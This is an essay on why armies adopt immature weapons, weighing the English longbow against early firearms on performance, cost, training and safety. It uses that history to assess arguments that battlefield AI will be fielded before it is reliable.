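# Why militaries adopt immature weapons and what that implies for battlefield AI

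## The question, the weapons and the terms

Handheld firearms entered European warfare in the fourteenth century and took more than two hundred years to replace the bow. Early guns were, by most accounts, slow, inaccurate and dangerous to the men who fired them, so historians have long asked why armies wanted them. The usual answer is that guns were cheap, quick to learn, effective in large numbers and suited to new ways of fighting. Popular writers have since applied that answer to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that armies will field it for much the same reasons and just as early in its development.

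England shows the puzzle most plainly because English soldiers argued about it in print. In 1595 the Privy Council, the ministers through whom Elizabeth I governed, ordered bowmen to become musketeers, according to *Henry Knyvett*, Chetham's Library's note on a manuscript in its collection. A year after the order, Sir Henry Knyvett, a knight who had fought the Spanish off Calais, finished a plan for England's defence that still called for archers and longbow training. He intended a copy for the queen.

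Sir John Smythe had made the case for the longbow at greater length in *Certain Discourses* (1590). He wrote that officers home from the wars in the Low Countries and France overrated the musket and the caliver (a lighter gun) and wanted the longbow "utterly suppressed and extinguished". He thought those wars were too disorderly to have taught anyone the art of war, since the soldiers were unpaid and lived off plunder.

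Advocates of firearms were just as sure. Sir Roger Williams, in his *Briefe Discourse of VVarre*, preferred 500 musketeers to 1,500 archers. Humfrey Barwick put "the disability of the long bowe" in the full title of *A breefe discourse, concerning the force and effect of all manuall weapons*. In Robert Barret's dialogue *The Theorike and Practike of Moderne VVarres* (1598), a gentleman reminds a captain how many battles the English had won with their bows. The captain replies, "Sir, then was then, and now is now." He grants that bows still have some uses, but none to match the gun's.

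Most modern writers have agreed with Smythe about the longbow, so the question remains open. Charles Chenevix Trench, in *From Arquebus to Rifle*, ranked it as the deadliest personal weapon in the world until the middle of the nineteenth century. The thesis *The Medieval English Longbow* counts its abandonment among the weapon's "fascinating mysteries", arguing that firearms replaced it while it was still the better weapon.

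### Longbow, crossbow and matchlock

A longbow is a single long stave of wood with a string. The archer fits an arrow to the string, draws it with the strength of his arm and back, and lets go. William Garrard's *The Arte of VVarre*, an Elizabethan manual, advises that each man's bow suit his strength and that he wear nothing on his arms, so that he can draw the arrow back to its head. It also recommends waxed strings and dry feathers.

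A crossbow is a short, stiff bow fixed across a wooden stock. The crossbowman pulls the string back by hand, or with a hook, lever or small winch, until a catch holds it. He then lays a bolt in a groove and releases the string with a trigger. Because the catch holds the string, he can take his time aiming.

A matchlock is a gun set off by a burning cord, called a match, which is soaked in saltpetre so that it smoulders slowly. The shooter pours coarse powder down the barrel, pushes a ball down on top of it, and puts a little fine powder in a small pan outside the barrel. When he pulls the trigger, a clamp above the pan lowers the match into it. The fine powder flashes, and the flame runs through a hole into the barrel and fires the main charge. The procedure put loose powder close to a lit match, and doing the steps in order took practice. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded Dutch troops against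 Spain, split loading and firing into forty-two steps with a word of command for each, as Frederic Baumgartner (2023) recounts in *Handarms and firearms*.

The arquebus and the musket were both shoulder-fired smoothbores, meaning their barrels had no spiral grooves to spin the ball. The arquebus appeared in the fifteenth century. The musket followed in the early sixteenth as a heavier version that could pierce plate armour, and its name later spread to lighter guns.

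### From the fire lance to the musket

Gunpowder weapons began in China with the fire lance, a long staff with a tube of gunpowder at its end, which the soldier lit to throw flame at the enemy. Some historians place its origin as early as 950. According to *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons* (2022), the first evidence that is hard to dispute is an account of the siege of De'an in 1132, when Jin dynasty armies attacked a Southern Song city. Metal guns followed. Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* describes two from north-western China that may date to the early thirteenth century, one of which still had an iron ball and some powder in its barrel. The oldest surviving firearm with a secure date is a bronze hand cannon from Heilongjiang, in the north-east, cast no later than 1288.

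Guns reached Europe by the 1320s. Most historians credit the Mongols with bringing gunpowder west, but they disagree about whether the weapons came too. The earliest European picture of a gun is in a treatise that the scholar Walter de Milemete gave to Edward III of England on his accession in 1327. *The Development of Gunpowder Weapons in Late Medieval England* (Spencer 2016) describes the picture as showing a cauldron-shaped gun on a trestle, shooting something like an arrow at a building. The first certain use of guns in Europe was at a siege in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, in 1331.

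Guns that one man could carry appeared on battlefields later in the fourteenth century. Pictures of the time show gunners marching among bowmen and crossbowmen, the historian Robert Holmes noted in a 2021 HistoryNet article, and in such a formation the gunner's task was to stop enemies who got close. These hand guns had no trigger, so the gunner held the tube in one hand and lit the powder with a burning stick or match in the other. He braced the butt against the middle of his chest, and the recoil often broke his breastbone, according to Baumgartner.

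By about 1460 German gunsmiths had worked out most of what made the arquebus usable. Granulated powder gave a stronger push, a barrel of about 40 inches balanced performance against weight, and a stock borrowed from the crossbow absorbed some of the recoil. The matchlock let the shooter hold the gun with both hands. Town militias bought the gun first, to defend their walls. Field armies began to include arquebusiers during the wars in Italy after 1494.

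England moved later and in stages. Spencer (2025), in *Change and Continuity in English Armies, 1453–1513*, finds that the bow remained England's most important infantry weapon until the end of the fifteenth century. Of the 11,451 men whom Edward IV led to France in 1475, all but 1,278 were paid as archers, though by then some carried pikes or bills (hooked blades on poles). Historians used to call this backward, but several now argue that English armies kept winning and had little reason to change.

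Sixteenth-century muster figures show the shift to firearms. myArmoury's *Renaissance Armies* counts fewer than 2,000 arquebusiers among the 28,000 English foot soldiers who went to France in 1544, and Henry VIII hired Spaniards and Italians to make up the shortfall. English companies in Ireland in 1558 had about fifty longbowmen and fifty arquebusiers each. In 1584 a Leicestershire company had 80 men with firearms and 40 archers. The bow declined less in the coastal counties, where Weapons and Warfare's *Trayned Band drilling* gives 40 percent firearms and 32 percent bows in the mid-1580s. London's trained bands, the part of the militia that drilled regularly, dropped the bow in 1588, and the national order followed in 1595. In country districts, men still brought bows to musters well into the seventeenth century.

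The gun's invention, first use, wide adoption and replacement of the bow were separate events, but people arguing about the gun often treat them as one. Chinese makers had invented it by the thirteenth century, and Europeans first used it in war around 1330. Handheld guns were widely adopted, meaning that field armies counted on having them, after 1494. They replaced the bow in England about a century later. The hand gun of 1400 and the musket of 1595 were very different weapons, so a claim that "the gun" was worse than "the bow" needs a date.

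### What makes a weapon immature

A weapon is immature if it is inferior, unreliable or untested when an army fields it. An inferior weapon performs worse than the one already in service on some stated measure, such as range or rate of fire. An unreliable weapon fails often or in ways its user cannot foresee. An untested weapon is one whose failure rate in realistic conditions nobody has measured.

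A weapon can have any one of these faults without the others. If Williams was right about the musket, the bows that some English militiamen still carried in the 1620s were inferior, but they were dependable and centuries of use had shown what they could do. Early cast-iron cannon were unreliable and frequently burst, killing gunners and bystanders. But they were hardly inferior, since they ended sieges quickly, and gunners knew the danger from long experience. The uranium bomb that American airmen dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 was untested, since nobody had set one off before, but it worked and was far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

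Premature adoption is fielding a weapon when the army would have done better to wait or to test it for longer. Adopting an immature weapon is not always premature, because an army can gain from a weapon with obvious faults. One reason is learning through use, the improvement in a weapon and its tactics that comes only from making it and fighting with it. Operational testing is meant to provide some of that knowledge earlier, by having ordinary users try the weapon in realistic conditions before the army fields it widely.

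Doctrine is an army's agreed way of fighting, including its formations, drill and way of combining different arms. Massing means using many weapons at once so that numbers make up for the weakness of each. It works best when the weapons fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of many weapons at once because they share a flaw. Rain could cause this in matchlocks, which is why Garrard wanted match and powder "verie drie". Identical copies of one piece of software can also fail together.

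### The kinds of battlefield AI

The term "military AI" covers systems that have little in common. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another, and that people debating military AI should name the system they mean. Four kinds matter most for the comparison with guns.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. Armies have used simple versions since the 1970s. Newer ones learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, and they search drone footage, intercepted calls and social media for signs of the enemy. Some also nominate targets, as Israel's Lavender does by scoring people on how likely they are to pose a threat. The usual worry about these systems is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's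 output without enough checking, so that a human with the final say may do little more than agree.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone onto its target over the last stretch of flight, even if the radio link is lost. Wood and colleagues discuss it as "last mile" autonomy. Ukrainian firms developed it because Russian jamming kept cutting the link between pilot and drone. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, the main concerns are how reliably the software stays on it and what the drone hits when the software fails.

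An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate modern AI. Some anti-radar missiles have worked this way for decades, within narrow limits. Machine learning allows longer and more open-ended missions, including ones carried out by aircraft that plan their own attacks or swarms that coordinate among themselves. Terminal guidance is only a small step from autonomy, since a drone that can also find a new target after losing its link is an autonomous weapon.

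Large language models are programs, trained on a great deal of text, that can write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. Vendors offer them to military staffs for preparing briefings, drafting reports and searching intelligence in plain language. They do not fire weapons, but a mistake in a summary can be passed up the chain of command and lead to a strike.

### The argument from guns to AI

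*The future of war is the future of society* (2025), a Noahpinion blog post, is a recent popular version of the comparison. It quotes its author's 2013 article, in which a farmer with "a long metal tube and just two weeks' worth of training" defeats a mounted archer of 1400 who has trained for war all his life. The article argues that men with guns won out because they were "cheap and easy to train", and that the same logic would turn against them once "autonomous drone militaries become cheaper than infantry at any scale". By 2025 the author thought the war in Ukraine had proved the forecast right, and expected AI to replace human pilots, who are scarce and whose radio links the enemy can jam. On this view, states would have no real choice, since those that failed to become gunpowder empires in earlier centuries were conquered.

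With a claim about safety added, the argument has five premises:

1. Early handheld guns were worse weapons than bows.
2. Armies took them up anyway because they were cheap, quick to learn, easy to mass and suited to new doctrine.
3. Battlefield AI offers armies the same advantages.
4. Armies will therefore field AI before it is reliable.
5. Rivalry between states will weaken the checks that might have caught its faults.

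The second and third come from Noahpinion, as does the rivalry in the fifth. The post does not describe the early gun as a poor weapon or discuss testing.

Each premise could be true or false independently of the others. Guns might have been both cheap and better than bows, in which case the puzzle about England largely disappears. Quick training is a separate claim from low price, and *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (Bow vs. Musket, 2017) disputes the training claim. The third premise needs checking for each kind of AI, because a guidance module may cost little and need little training, while a whole headquarters must learn to use a targeting system. The fourth also changes the fault in question, from inferior guns to unreliable software. The fifth does not depend on guns, because rivalry could weaken testing even if the first four were all wrong.

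## How early firearms compared with bows and crossbows

The first premise, that early handheld guns were worse weapons than bows, is hard to test for the hand gun of 1400 because there are few relevant measurements. The arquebuses and muskets of the late sixteenth century are easier to judge because armouries still own thousands of them and researchers have test-fired some.

In *Material Culture and Military History*, Krenn, Kalaus and Hall describe the most thorough trials, held in Austria in 1988 and 1989. Peter Krenn directed the provincial armoury at Graz, which holds more than 7,800 old muskets and pistols. He and his staff picked sixteen, mostly plain soldiers' weapons, the oldest from 1571 and the newest from after 1750. Two had dangerous flaws in the metal, so Paul Kalaus, an Austrian army engineer, fired the other fourteen on an army range, 325 times in all. He clamped each gun in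 a fixed frame, set off the charge electrically instead of with a match or flint, and used modern black powder in whatever amount suited that gun best. Instruments timed the balls at about 8 and 24 metres from the muzzle.

Kalaus therefore tested the barrel and the ball at their best, without a nervous soldier or a damp match. His figures cannot show how often a gun misfired, how long it took to load, or how guns performed before 1571. Nobody at Graz shot a bow for comparison.

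### Accuracy and range

For the accuracy test, Kalaus fired about eighteen shots from each long gun at a target 100 metres away. The target was 167 centimetres tall and 30 wide, about the size of a standing man. Only one gun, an Austrian rifle from the later eighteenth century, hit it significantly more often than chance, and the two older rifles did badly. Bert Hall, the University of Toronto historian who wrote the article's interpretation of the results, counts six of the ten long guns as hitting the target purely by random variation. The frames held the guns on target, so poor aim does not explain the misses.

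"Chance" here means that aiming did not decide which balls hit, but a fair number still would have. The long guns on average spread their shots over about half a square metre, roughly the area of the target itself, and many of the balls that missed the man would have passed close enough to hit whoever stood next to him.

A smoothbore ball swerves because it spins. It has to be slightly smaller than the barrel for the soldier to load it, so it knocks against the sides on its way out and leaves the muzzle spinning in an unpredictable direction. The spinning surface drags air with it, which makes air move faster past one side of the ball than the other, and the difference in pressure pushes the ball sideways. This is the Magnus effect, which also bends a sliced golf shot. The spin differs from one shot to the next, so the shooter cannot correct for it, and better workmanship cannot remove it.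 Rifling works because it gives every ball the same spin around its line of flight.

Smythe had noticed the symptom in 1590. He complained that bullets smaller than the bore "fly uncertainly", and that the error grew with distance.

In the Graz tests, the pistols seem to have been more accurate than the muskets mostly because they were fired from closer range. Kalaus shot the two pistols at 30 metres instead of 100, and they hit the man-sized target 85 and 99 percent of the time. Hall takes this as a sign that pistols were better weapons than historians had thought. But the area over which shots scatter grows at least with the square of the distance, so a spread of half a square metre at 100 metres shrinks to less than a tenth of that at 30, which is about what the pistols managed. By this estimate, a musket in a fixed frame would also have hit a man nearly every time at 30 metres.

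Eighteenth-century armies ran their own trials, in which soldiers fired at a target about 30 metres long and 2 metres high, representing the front of an enemy battalion. The nineteenth-century writer Moritz Thierbach pooled the Prussian, Bavarian and French results and found that 60 percent of shots hit at 75 metres, 40 percent at 150, 25 percent at 225 and 20 percent at 300. Hall suspects that even these figures are too high.

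Smythe granted that a musket with good powder would carry a ball 480 to 600 yards, and his opponent Sir Roger Williams said it could still kill at 600. But Smythe thought this reach was useless, because a musketeer who misjudged his sights by the length of a grain of wheat would "work as much effect against the Moon, as against the Enemy". The Spaniards, whom he thought the best shots in Europe, did not let musketeers fire volleys beyond 160 to 200 yards. Experienced arquebusiers, he wrote, held their fire until 40 paces or less. Against charging lancers, he wanted musketeers to wait until the horses were 15 or 20 yards away. He also claimed that in long skirmishes, with both sides firing many thousands of bullets at 100 yards or less, fewer than thirty men might be killed or hurt.

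It is not clear that the longbow was more accurate than early firearms. Chenevix Trench, who thought it was, admitted that there are "abundant legends, but few reliable statistics". Smythe wrote that archers could shoot a light arrow 360 yards or more, but he thought shooting at the enemy from that distance was as absurd as long-range musketry. Williams put the limit for doing "any great hurt" with a bow at about 240 yards. The arrow's lower speed also made moving targets harder to hit. A heavy war arrow leaves a strong longbow at a little over 50 metres a second, so it takes about two seconds to travel 100 metres, in which time a man can walk a couple of paces and a horse can go much further. A musket ball covers that distance in about a third of a second.

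### Force and penetration

The old guns did best on muzzle speed. The Graz balls left the barrel at an average of 454 metres a second, well above the speed of sound, and ten of the thirteen guns for which the article gives a range fell between 400 and 500.

The balls slowed quickly, though. A sphere has high drag because it leaves a wide wake, and the Graz balls lost about 2.5 metres a second per metre over the first 24 metres, compared with 0.6 to 1 for modern bullets. The article's summary states that the bullets lost most of their energy within 30 to 50 metres, which seems too strong. At the rate Kalaus measured, an average ball would have lost about a quarter of its energy by 24 metres and a little under half by 50.

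A musket ball left the barrel with far more energy than an arrow or crossbow bolt. A 31-gram ball from one of the Graz flintlocks carries about 3,200 joules at the average muzzle speed. Archers shooting replicas of the heavy yew bows from the *Mary Rose*, an English warship that sank in 1545, give a war arrow roughly 130 joules. A heavy steel crossbow delivers energy of the same order, perhaps somewhat more. An arrow's narrow point concentrates its force, so the gap in penetration is smaller than the gap in energy, but a more than twentyfold difference in energy is hard to make up for. At short range such arrows go through mail and some thin plate, but a good breastplate generally stops them.

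To compare wounds, Kalaus fired into blocks of soap, which keep the shape of the hole. A 27-gram ball from an early gun left a cavity of 369 cubic centimetres at 9 metres and 155 at 100 metres. Hall stresses this 58 percent drop, compared with 31 percent for a modern assault rifle. But the rifle's cavity at 100 metres was only 70 cubic centimetres, so the early gun still did about twice the damage at that distance.

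Armour greatly reduced the damage. Kalaus put 3 millimetres of modern steel and two layers of linen in front of the soap and fired the 27-gram ball again from 9 metres. The ball went through, but the cavity shrank from 369 cubic centimetres to 25, about the size an old pistol made in bare soap. He then fired a pistol at a piece of horse armour made in Augsburg in the 1570s, just under 3 millimetres thick. The 9.5-gram ball struck at 436 metres a second with 907 joules, pierced the plate and stopped in the linen behind. The experimenters thought that a man wearing the plate would have suffered only bruises.

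Hall concludes that early guns "simply were very ineffective weapons against properly armoured knights". He bases this on thin evidence, a single shot at one plate from a pistol whose ball had less than a third of a musket ball's muzzle energy. A plate that could absorb 907 joules would almost certainly have stopped an arrow carrying 130, so the test is stronger evidence against the bow than against the gun. Cap and Ball's *Material analysis of the shoulder armor from the battle of Mohács 1526* gives reasons to distrust any single shooting test of this kind. Whether an arquebus ball pierced armour at Mohács depended on the ball's size, shape and speed, the distance, and the plate's thickness, quality and angle.

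Soldiers of the time had little doubt that muskets could pierce armour. Even Smythe wrote that no armour a man could wear would resist musket bullets. He said the Duke of Alba, the Spanish commander in the Low Countries, had added musketeers because so many German horsemen and infantry officers had begun wearing breastplates that could stop an arquebus ball. Williams, whose case against archers appears in Bow vs. Musket's *Sir Roger William's Briefe Discourse of VVarre* (2015), thought bowmen could hurt only the horses of well-armoured cavalry, not the riders. Modern judgments are similar. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a series of essays by a historian, bows and crossbows did little immediate harm to armoured infantry with shields and had to wear them down through prolonged shooting, whereas a musket could disable or kill almost anyone it hit.

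Smythe answered that gunshot wounds were less deadly than people supposed. For each man who died on the field from a bullet, he wrote, four others recovered or lived on maimed, while rust on arrowheads made wounds fester. He also argued plausibly that a horse with a bullet in it often galloped on as if nothing had happened, while one with a barbed arrow shaking in its flesh kicked and bucked until it threw its rider and disordered the horses around it. Williams granted that bows could hurt horses but doubted that archers would get many chances, since cavalry seldom charged men behind trenches or pikes and usually brought gunmen along.

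### Rate of shooting, weather and powder

The bow's clearest advantage was its rate of shooting. Smythe estimated that an archer could shoot four or five arrows in the time an arquebusier took to load and fire once. A practised archer with a heavy bow can shoot perhaps six arrows a minute, though not for long. ACOUP gives a reload time of up to 30 seconds for the earlier matchlocks. Infantry might need two or three minutes to walk through a musket's effective range, so each musketeer facing them would get only a few shots, and only the last of those would hit often.

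Loading faster made early firearms less reliable and more dangerous. Smythe explained that a careful man pushed paper or felt down on top of the ball to hold it against the powder. When a man skipped this step to save time, part of the powder blew out of the muzzle unburnt, and the ball could roll out if he let the barrel dip. Smythe thought men who loaded this way were more fit to scare crows than to fight. After seven or eight quick shots, the gun was also hot enough to be dangerous.

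The gun's disadvantage was much smaller against the crossbow than against the longbow, because a crossbowman winding a heavy steel bow could shoot only one or two bolts a minute. The crossbow was the relevant comparison for most armies on the Continent, since England's old enemies, as Williams remarked, had used crossbows and had few or no longbowmen. That may be part of the reason they switched to guns sooner than England did.

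Bad weather also affected guns more than bows. Rain, hail or snow could wet the priming powder, put out the match or spoil the powder in the flask, and a strong wind could blow the priming out of the pan. Damp air could also get into a badly closed flask, and the charge would then hiss in the barrel until the shooter lost his aim. According to Smythe, archers needed only waxed bows, glued strings and a couple of spares. Williams disagreed, writing that time and bad weather weakened both bows and the men who drew them. Smythe replied that good yew did not weaken. Neither man gave a count of misfires or failures, so their accounts show what went wrong with each weapon but not how often.

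Powder had been a more basic problem in the fourteenth century. The best evidence comes from the Medieval Gunpowder Research Group's *The Ho Experiments* (2002), a report on nineteen shots from a replica of the Loshult gun, a small Swedish piece that the group took as typical of the mid-1300s. The researchers made charcoal, refined sulphur from Iceland, and mixed powders to medieval recipes. For the simplest powder, they stirred the dry ingredients together for a minute or two. On a Danish army range, they set the gun on a wooden bed at 45 degrees, loaded it with 50 grams of powder and a 184-gram lead ball, and tracked the ball by radar.

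| Powder | Speed of two shots (metres a second) |
|---|---|
| Recipe of about 1300, mixed dry | 69 and 133 |
| Same recipe, ground damp and dried | 165 and 188 |
| Recipe of the late 1300s, mixed dry | 210 and 142 |
| Factory-made meal powder | 145 and 157 |
| Factory-made rifle powder | 240 and 268 |
| Factory-made cannon powder | 224 and 230 |

In the first row, two shots with the same recipe and the same weights of powder and ball landed at 275 and 500 metres. The faster ball had nearly four times the energy of the slower one. The group could not tell whether the mixing or the loading caused the difference. Results were steadier with factory powder and with the batch the researchers ground damp, which suggests the mixing was the cause.

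Two shots of each kind give only a rough idea, and the results are probably better than a medieval gunner would have got, because the group used pure modern saltpetre. They had meant to use saltpetre extracted from the waste of an old stable, as a medieval maker might have done, but powder made with it was hard to light. The Loshult gun was also a small artillery piece, not a hand gun, so these speeds do not apply to a weapon that one man held. The variation between shots probably would apply, because it came from the powder or the loading. By the definitions used here, the early gun was unreliable as well as inferior, because a man using dry-mixed powder could not know whether his next shot would carry half as far as the last.

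### Danger to the user

A bow could snap, but a loaded gun could go off even when no one was using it. Gunn and Gromelski (2023), in *Firearms accidents in sixteenth-century England*, examined about 9,000 coroners' inquest reports and found 96 deaths from guns or gunpowder, the first in 1519. More than a third of the dead had been trying to use the gun themselves. Others were servants, children and passers-by.

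More than half of the accidents involved a gun that fired unexpectedly. Sparks from a match or a kitchen fire set some off. In other cases damp powder caught late, sometimes just as the shooter looked down the barrel to see what was wrong. In December 1597 a labourer in Westmorland, John Judson, could not get his gun to fire, even with a neighbour's help. They carried it home, where it went off in the neighbour's hands and hit Judson in the stomach. Newer locks that struck a spark from flint or pyrites needed no burning match, but the gun could fire if someone put it down too hard, and one went off when a small dog jumped on the table where it lay.

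The second largest group of deaths came from guns that burst or broke apart, often because the owner had put in too much powder. It was hard to tell whether a muzzle-loader was already loaded, and people left guns loaded for a month or more because loading was a nuisance. A few shooters died from the recoil, some after bracing the gun against the chest or stomach. Powder also killed people when no gun was involved. At Godshill on the Isle of Wight in 1567, a man knocked a dish of drying powder onto hot coals, and the fire spread to a small barrel whose blast crushed his head against a doorpost.

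These coroners' records cannot give an accident rate, because nobody counted the guns in use or the shots fired. Gun deaths rose from under 1 percent of all fatal accidents before about 1580 to around 2 percent in the last two decades of the century, but gun ownership was also rising. Only about one in six of the shooters identified in the reports was a soldier or sailor. Two-thirds of the victims died instantly, but this does not refute Smythe's claim that most men survived gunshot wounds, because coroners held inquests only when someone had died. Still, the reports describe wounds up to 12 inches deep and shot that passed through the body, which supports Williams's view of what a ball could do at close range.

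### Did performance drive adoption?

Hall concludes from the Graz tests that the effectiveness of early small arms "could never have been the primary reason" for their wide adoption, and that historians should look instead at price, training and the psychology of soldiers. His best evidence is that Kalaus found no ballistically significant improvement between sixteenth- and eighteenth-century guns, although locks and methods of making barrels and stocks got better. This finding is a problem for Geoffrey Parker and other historians who explain the gun's triumph by its steady progress.

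If muskets shot as well in the 1580s as in 1700, that is less of a problem for the view that the gun was already the better weapon. No European army would have gone back to bows in 1700, so the musket's ballistics would already have been good enough in the 1580s. Hall does not compare muskets with bows. He shows that muskets were inaccurate against a man-sized target at 100 metres, but not that archers did better at the distances where men fought. He also grants that firearms were "potentially much more lethal than the weapons they supplanted", which concedes much of the case that the gun was better.

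David Eltis favours the gun, and the website Bow vs. Musket quotes him against the historian Michael Roberts, who held that the bow was superior to the sixteenth-century gun. Much of the evidence for Eltis's view comes from Humfrey Barwick and Williams, who had both fought in France and the Low Countries. Barwick had long experience of both weapons and held that the gun beat the longbow in range, accuracy and killing power. Modern writers have not always represented him fairly, according to the site's *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick* (2015). It says that Thomas Esper, whose 1965 article on the longbow's replacement many later historians cited, wrongly reported that Barwick claimed no accurate range for the arquebus beyond 8 to 10 yards. The site openly favours the gun, so its summary of Barwick also needs some caution.

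Williams preferred 500 musketeers to 1,500 archers. If each archer shot four or five times as fast as a gunner, as Smythe thought, then Williams was valuing one musket ball at twelve to fifteen arrows. That seems high against men in wool coats at 150 yards, but it may be too low against men in breastplates at 30 yards, since most of the arrows that hit them would do no harm.

Williams and Smythe also had different archers in mind. Williams wrote that fewer than 1,000 of 5,000 bowmen could shoot strongly, and that after three or four months in the field scarcely 500 could. Smythe denied that campaigning ruined archers more than gunmen, who needed strength and sound joints to handle a heavy musket. But he admitted that England by then had few good archers, and blamed magistrates for failing to enforce the laws requiring archery practice. So Smythe was defending the longbow as well-practised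 archers would use it, while Williams was judging it by the archers that Elizabethan commanders had.

Hall's inference looks right in some cases. Ostrowski (2010), in *The Replacement of the Composite Reflex Bow by Firearms in the Muscovite Cavalry*, argues that Russian horsemen switched to carbines and pistols in the seventeenth century although these were not better weapons than the short, powerful bows they already had. The carbine had a very short range, and a rider more or less had to stop his horse or dismount to reload it, so the weapons' performance cannot explain the change.

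For infantry, the first premise is about half true. The fourteenth-century hand gun was probably worse than a good bow on nearly every count, though the evidence is mostly indirect. In the later sixteenth century, guns still shot more slowly than longbows, performed worse in bad weather, failed more often and were more dangerous to the user, but they were much better at piercing armour and did more damage when they hit. Nobody has tested the accuracy of the two together under fair conditions, and the common belief that the longbow was far more accurate rests mainly on its reputation. A captain who expected to meet armoured men at close range, with archers of the quality Williams described, had good reason to choose the musket for its performance alone. In wet weather or against light horsemen, he might have preferred Smythe's archers.

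## Cost and training time

The usual explanation for the gun's success is its low cost more than its performance. But an army paid for the weapon, for each shot, for training the soldier who carried it, and for replacing him if he died, deserted or fell ill. A weapon could save money on one of these and waste it on another.

### The price of a gun and of a shot

Some of the best early price figures come from Holland. *Prices of Weapons and Munitions in Early Sixteenth Century Holland* (Ward, 2004) collects what towns such as Leiden and Gouda paid for arms during a war with neighbouring Guelders, and *Prices of Weapons in Early 16th C Holland* (Bow vs. Musket, 2021) lists the main prices. For England, *16th century prices of weapons* (Bow vs. Musket, 2015) draws on a nineteenth-century history of the southern counties. Its list spells "arquebus" as "harquebus". Twelve pence made a shilling,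 and twenty shillings a pound.

| | Holland, 1508–1523 (stuivers) | England, sixteenth century (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 0.14 | 24–40 |
| Steel crossbow | 30 or more | no figure |
| Handheld gun | 21–32.5 | 96 (harquebus), 240 (caliver) |
| Arrow | 0.14 | 1.2–2.5 |
| Crossbow bolt | 0.42 | no figure |
| Pound of gunpowder | 2–8 | about 12 |
| Powder and ball for one shot | 0.05–0.5 | 0.4–0.7 |
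| A day's wage | 3–4 | 8 |

A plain Dutch gun cost between five and eleven days' wages. Leiden paid 51 stuivers, or about two weeks' wages, for a gun with a powder horn, priming powder and match. In England a harquebus cost two to four times as much as a bow, and a caliver six to ten times.

The Dutch price for longbows, 14 stuivers a hundred, is hard to believe. A bowyer would have had to finish more than twenty bows a day to earn a labourer's wage, before paying for wood. Bow vs. Musket reports from first-hand experience that making one with hand tools takes days. But even if the true price was twenty times higher, the bow was still the cheapest missile weapon on sale in Holland.

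Guns and crossbows were closer in price. The historian Bert Hall puts a gun at under half the price of a crossbow, but the Dutch prices support him only if the crossbow's windlass is counted and the gun's accessories are not. Nobody recorded what Leiden paid for eight steel crossbows in 1508, but the town also bought one windlass, the small winch that draws the string, for 30 stuivers. Ward reasons that a crossbow with a spare steel bow can hardly have cost less than its winch. If so, a crossbow alone cost about as much as a gun. A crossbow with its own windlass would have cost 60 stuivers or more. A bare gun cost less than half that, but a gun with its accessories cost 51.

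In England, an arrow cost two or three times as much as the powder and lead for one gunshot. The price per shot in the table assumes half a pound of powder for every pound of lead, which gives twenty caliver shots or twelve musket shots for eightpence. But a caliver cost 200 pence more than the best bow and saved about three-quarters of a penny a shot, so its owner had to fire some 260 times to make up the difference. Archers could also reuse their arrows in practice. In Holland, a heavy gun firing the best powder cost more per shot than a bow or crossbow, while a light gun firing coarse powder cost less.

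Price did not decide whether the longbow survived. Leiden's magistrates were careful with the town's money, but they abolished the inexpensive weapon, calling it "of very little value and defence". They required men on watch to carry a crossbow, a handgun, a halberd, a pike or something similar.

Guns did become cheaper later. *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest* (Hoffman 2006) compares the prices of English and French weapons with the wages of skilled craftsmen and the cost of materials from the late Middle Ages to the eighteenth century. Prices of muskets, pistols and artillery fell by more than wages and materials can explain, so makers must have become more productive. For most of the weapons, Hoffman estimates the gain at more than 0.5 percent a year, which would cut the cost of making a gun by about two-fifths over a century. For French muskets it was only 0.1 percent.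 His data are patchy, and each estimate depends heavily on the first and last prices available. Still, the trend suggests that guns became cheap partly because armies bought them, so low prices cannot fully explain why armies began buying them.

### The argument that guns were quick to learn

Michael Roberts, who in the 1950s proposed that a "military revolution" had remade European armies, argued that guns made training simpler and cheaper. Esper's *The Replacement of the Longbow by Firearms in the English Army* (1965) argues that the longbow was still the better weapon, but that fewer and fewer Englishmen practised enough to use it well, and guns required far less practice. The thesis *The Medieval English Longbow* makes the same argument and adds that no other European army adopted the longbow, because it required constant practice.

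There is good physical evidence for half of this argument, that archers needed years of training. *Rebellion and Warfare in the Tudor State* (Hodgkins, 2013) puts the pull of an average English war bow at 150 to 160 pounds, and that of the heaviest at about 190. Archers twisted their whole bodies into the draw. Skeletons from the *Mary Rose* have abnormally developed shoulder blades, which Hodgkins attributes to years of shooting such bows. Bishop Hugh Latimer recalled being bought bigger bows as he grew up, and he thought that men "shall never shoot well unless they be brought up to it", which nobody seems to have said of the musket.

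The other half of the argument, that gunners needed little training, has less support. Lindsay Boynton, the historian of the Elizabethan militia, thought it "bears all the marks of a propagandist's sophistry", in a passage that appears in Bow vs. Musket's *Lindsay Boynton, The Elizabethan Militia, 1967*. He pointed out that English training became longer and more formal just as firearms spread. Under the old system, officers briefly drilled the county levies on their way to battle. The government replaced the levies with trained bands as the core of the army because it had decided that pikemen and gunners needed regular instruction.

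David Eltis found that, in the sixteenth-century debate over bows and guns, even writers who doubted the gun thought it needed experienced men. "None of them argue that the new weapons economised on training," he wrote. Bow vs. Musket compiles what its author believes is a complete list of published English comments on the question, and none of them praises guns as quick or cheap to learn. Several writers said the reverse. Robert Barret warned that gunners without skill "may do unto themselves more hurt then good", and wanted the militia's old bows and bills to go to untrained men. Thomas Kellie, who favoured the bow, said an unskilled musketeer might injure himself and many around him, while an archer could not. A Captain Yorke, writing from the siege of Rouen in 1593, suggested giving bows and pikes to the labourers who dug the trenches, since these were "natural weapons" that needed no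 teaching. Other soldiers thought pikes useless without drill, so he cannot have expected much of the labourers.

The Privy Council agreed, writing in 1584 that training the "shot", as it called gunners, was "of the first importance". It sent similar orders in 1586 and 1588. It had reason to worry about accidents. During a skirmish at the siege of Leith, in Scotland, an ill-trained man bent to scoop up powder while holding a lit match, and the explosion killed and injured more men than the fighting did. Smythe reported with some satisfaction that musketeers at a demonstration at Tilbury muddled their drill and fired into each other's necks, backs and legs.

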